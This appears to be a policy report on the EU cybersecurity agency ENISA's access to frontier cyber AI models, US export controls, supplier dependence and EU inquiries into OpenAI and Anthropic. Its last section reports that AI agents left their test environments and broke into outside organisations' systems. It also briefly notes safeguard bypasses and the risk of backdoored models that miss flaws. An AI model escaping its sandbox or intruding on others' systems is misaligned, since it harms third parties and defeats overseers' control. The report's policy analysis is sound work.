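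Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 in June. It also released Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, to the public. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

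ENISA was not among those who got Mythos 5 at that point. The Commission confirmed the agency's access on 10 September, about 100 days after the offer. The American order was in force for only 18 of those days, so it does not explain most of the wait.

Negotiating terms probably took up much of the rest. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports months of intensive talks about how far ENISA could use the model. In June a source told Agence Europe that the EU still had to set up a framework for secure access. Security was a reasonable concern, because anyone who stole ENISA's login would have had one of the world's best tools for finding and exploiting flaws.

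However, Washington's influence may have lasted longer than 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Even after the controls ended, only approved American organisations could use it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is unclear whether the US government required that limit or Anthropic chose it.

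In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups also wrote to the Commission to ask for access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. The Commission has not said whether the political pressure made a difference.

### What ENISA received and how it tests the models

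ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already available to others. An insider told Techzine that the UK's AI Security Institute did not have version 5.1 either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU.

OpenAI was much faster. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because Astra is on general release and Mythos 5 never has been. ENISA could have used the ordinary version of Astra like any other customer. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the agency a version with fewer refusals.

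Abdullahi (2026) writes in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that the benefit of access is the chance to examine Mythos 5 without relying on Anthropic's assessments. ENISA's methods for doing this are mostly unpublished. The Commission has confirmed that ENISA is testing both models, but press accounts do not describe the tasks, scoring or results. The Next Web notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received.

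The configuration matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. If ENISA gives a model 100 tasks and it completes 60, refuses 30 and fails at 10, it has completed 60% of all the tasks but 86% of those it attempted. The first figure is more useful to an agency that would get the same configuration, and the second is closer to what an attacker who got around the safeguards could do.

ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to build a secure platform for such tests by the end of 2026. Participants will arrange their own access to the models, pay their own costs, and choose their own tools and methods. ENISA will control who can use the platform and will combine the results. This is cheap for ENISA, but the results will be hard to compare if one power company tests a model on old control software and another tests a different model on new websites. Requiring every participant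 to run the same small set of tasks would largely solve the problem.

Anthropic gave ENISA access voluntarily, and the legal power to demand it belongs to the Commission. The Commission also says the platform is for finding out how useful models are to defenders, not for checking whether companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Next Web treats ENISA's access as an early example of how the Act lets regulators examine powerful models, but these facts make that doubtful.

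### The EU's Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the American controls ended. The Commission wrote that frontier capabilities are mainly developed outside the EU and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use them. It warned that without its own computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe would keep relying on systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

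The main proposal on access is a "Blueprint", guidance on how AI companies can give European organisations access to their strongest cyber models. It should set criteria for different kinds of applicants, such as national authorities, hospital operators and researchers, and security requirements for those granted access. Companies would also tell the EU early about planned access programmes. If companies followed the Blueprint, rejected European applicants would at least know which criteria applied, which they don't always know under OpenAI's own vetting.

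The Blueprint will not place new obligations on companies, so they can ignore it. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as "mostly recommendations", which is fair for the part about access. The Commission's legal powers under the AI Act are for controlling risky models, not for making companies supply models to European defenders.

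| Proposal | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for access to advanced cyber models | End of 2026 | The Commission and ENISA were working on it in September |
| Secure platform for testing models in cyber defence | End of 2026 | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were testing American, Chinese and European models by October |
| Competition to develop AI that helps repair vulnerabilities | End of 2026 | Unclear |
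| European capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cyber skills | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Time on European public computers to train and run models for cyber defence | None | Unclear |

The plan names far less money than its ambitions for European models would require. The Commission puts the investment needed for independent frontier AI at hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private. Under its current long-term budget, the EU is spending €200 million on research into AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI. Even €200 billion would be a thousand times as much. The €200 million is for cyber tools, not for building a frontier model, so it could still achieve its purpose.

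### Losing access to a model overnight

Anthropic received the American order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply immediately. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so European agencies cannot tell what might lead to another one.

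The counterargument is that the interruption was short and left many other models available. Anthropic's older models kept working, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models. The order also met opposition in the United States. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had called for it to be lifted, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

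The effect of an 18-day interruption depends on what an agency uses the model for. An agency searching old software for flaws can resume where it stopped, and the patches it has already installed keep working. But an agency that relies on the model to watch a hospital's network at night may miss an intrusion on the first night. Agencies therefore need a replacement ready for monitoring much more than for source-code review.

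A future order could also be harder to reverse. In June Anthropic had to cut off Americans too, which gave American companies a reason to object. Programmes such as Daybreak vet their users, so OpenAI could probably exclude foreign agencies while still serving its American customers, and an order limited to foreigners would meet less resistance in Washington.

The Commission wants the Blueprint to include contingency measures for when a company or a foreign government withdraws access. These measures will be useful only if agencies practise them. ENISA could switch off its main model without warning for one day every few months and see which work stops. This would take little effort and would reveal problems that planners could overlook, such as a log-analysis tool that works with only one company's models.

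### Code and unpatched flaws on the supplier's computers

The data an agency sends to a supplier can include government code and details of unpatched flaws, and the supplier may keep it. Anthropic said in June that it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It is unclear whether the same rule applies to ENISA's use of Mythos 5.

With thirty-day retention, an agency that found ten flaws a day would have about 300 of them in the supplier's records at any time. As with Ukraine's list of flaws, faster patching would leave fewer of them useful to a thief.

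Sending code to an American supplier is less dangerous when the code is open source, since attackers can search it themselves. A supplier that keeps data for a limited time can also detect misuse of its model more easily than one that deletes everything immediately. But neither point justifies sending a supplier secret code or a map of a ministry's network. Agencies can use American models for public code and keep the most sensitive work on their own machines, even if the models there are weaker.

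### Models and prices that change

A successor to Mythos 5 appeared between Anthropic's offer and ENISA's first tests. ENISA told Techzine that speed was essential because frontier models keep advancing. An agency that spends three months negotiating and another three testing may reach conclusions about a model that few people still use.

A supplier can also change a model without renaming it. Before releasing Fable 5 again on 1 July, Anthropic added software to block attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund. This may have made Fable 5 safer, but it could also have made the model refuse tasks that defenders had relied on it to do in early June.

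Agencies should check each new version of a model before relying on it, but they should not insist on old versions, because most changes improve the models. For example, an agency could keep a private set of 50 programs with known flaws and run every new version on it several times. If the old version usually found about 40 of the flaws and the new one finds about 30, the agency can delay the switch and ask the supplier why the new version finds fewer.

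Prices are harder for one agency to influence. The Commission is considering joint procurement, in which several countries would negotiate for access together. A large buyer can ask for a fixed price over two years, or for several months' notice before the supplier retires a model. But if every country signed the same contract, a dispute over it would affect them all.

### One supplier's fault in many agencies

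Anthropic's Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by September, including ENISA and NATO, Techzine reports. OpenAI also supplies NATO and ENISA, along with national agencies and Ukraine. A mistake at either company could therefore affect many of the bodies that are supposed to help each other during an attack.

A shared model can fail in ways that are less obvious than going offline. If a model regularly overlooks one kind of faulty login check, twenty agencies that use it could each search their software and conclude that it has no such flaws. Their results would appear to confirm each other, although they all came from the same model.

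Relying on one supplier also has a benefit, because the supplier can correct a fault in its model for every agency at once. If twenty agencies ran their own models, each would have to install its own correction, and some would probably take months. But somebody has to notice the fault first, so at least a few agencies should check important software with a different company's model.

### Several suppliers, open-weight models and European models

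| Option | Who could cut off access | Where the code goes | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from two American companies | Either company, or Washington for both | To the suppliers, under contract | The best available |
| Open-weight models on the agency's own machines | Nobody, once the agency has downloaded them | It stays with the agency | Most of what Fable 5 does, but below Mythos 5, by the German Marshall Fund's July account |
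| Models from a European company | The company or a European government | To a European supplier, or nowhere if the agency runs the model itself | Unproven at the frontier |

Using several suppliers is the easiest option, and ENISA and NATO have both begun to do so. NATO's communications agency said it wanted to compare OpenAI's models with others, and NATO's place in Project Glasswing gives it a second set. A second supplier helps with outages, price rises and problems that one supplier's models miss.

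A second American supplier protects much less against US government orders than against unrelated outages. If two suppliers are each unavailable 5% of the time and their interruptions are unrelated, both will be unavailable at the same time only 0.25% of the time. But if a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from American orders that cover both companies, the figure rises to about 1.2%. Adding a third American company covered by the same orders would reduce it only to about 1%.

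Open-weight models are the best solution to this problem, but an agency has to buy or rent powerful computers and employ people to run them, which is easier for large agencies than small ones. The Commission's plan to open European public computers to cyber defenders could help the small agencies.

The evidence on how good these models are is encouraging but thin. The German Marshall Fund reported in July, without giving test results, that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Both Chinese and American models have changed since then, and GPT-6 Astra and its successors have raised the standard. ENISA forecast that by mid-2027 open-weight models would match the best models of mid-2026.

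The gap may not matter much for ordinary flaws. Anthropic examined the method that had alarmed the US government and found that Fable 5 had used it to identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the matter, and the only other model it named was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not open-weight. But if the claim is right, an agency could use a local model for simple flaws and save the restricted ones for difficult software.

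Stanciuc reported that ENISA is testing Chinese models. Running one locally keeps European code away from its developer, but the developer could have trained the model to overlook certain flaws or to write patches that introduce new ones. Agencies can test for this by planting flaws in sample programs and having a second model review the patches. These tests will not find every hidden fault, so a person should still read any patch for an important system.

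European models would not be subject to American orders and would avoid most of the worries about Chinese training. The plan says the Commission has chosen a consortium, EUROPA, to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, using European public computers. The German Marshall Fund points to steady growth at the French company Mistral. Neither source gives a cyber test result for a European model, so there is little basis yet for relying on one for difficult searches.

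The German Marshall Fund considers full independence neither achievable nor practical. It expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones. It cites the French and German domestic intelligence services, which have replaced data-analysis software from the American company Palantir with a European alternative. These examples are encouraging, but Palantir's software is much easier to replace than a frontier model because several European companies already make good alternatives.

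For now, an agency like ENISA would do best to use two American suppliers for public code, and an open-weight model on its own machines for secret code and emergencies. Another 18-day interruption would then be only an inconvenience, though Europe would still depend on American suppliers. Funding a European model is a worthwhile longer-term project, provided agencies do not postpone these cheaper measures while they wait for it.

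### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

While ENISA was gaining access to the companies' models, another part of the EU was examining the companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed in October that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*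 (2026) first reported the requests.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. No formal investigation had been announced by then.

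The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Commission can act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption makes most sense when an experiment can affect only the laboratory. If an agent breaks into someone else's computers, the victim suffers the same harm whether the developer was doing research or selling a product. But that is an argument about what the law should cover, and if the exemption as written includes these tests, it would be better for the EU to amend it, because companies need to know in advance which experiments could bring a fine.

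Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. Having to report the incident does not mean that the company broke another rule.

Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. Their replies to the Commission are unpublished, so it is unclear whether either will rely on the research exemption.

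The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. A fine would probably not affect European agencies' access, but the Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. It could cut off a model that ENISA was using, much as the US government did in June. That could be the right decision if the model were dangerous enough, and the Blueprint's contingency measures should cover that possibility too.

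The inquiries also put the Commission in an awkward position, because it negotiated for ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and may now have to penalise Anthropic, which granted it. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access for its own evaluations, so it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's goodwill. But using that power would take staff, and The Next Web reports that the office began enforcing the Act with a team of 36.
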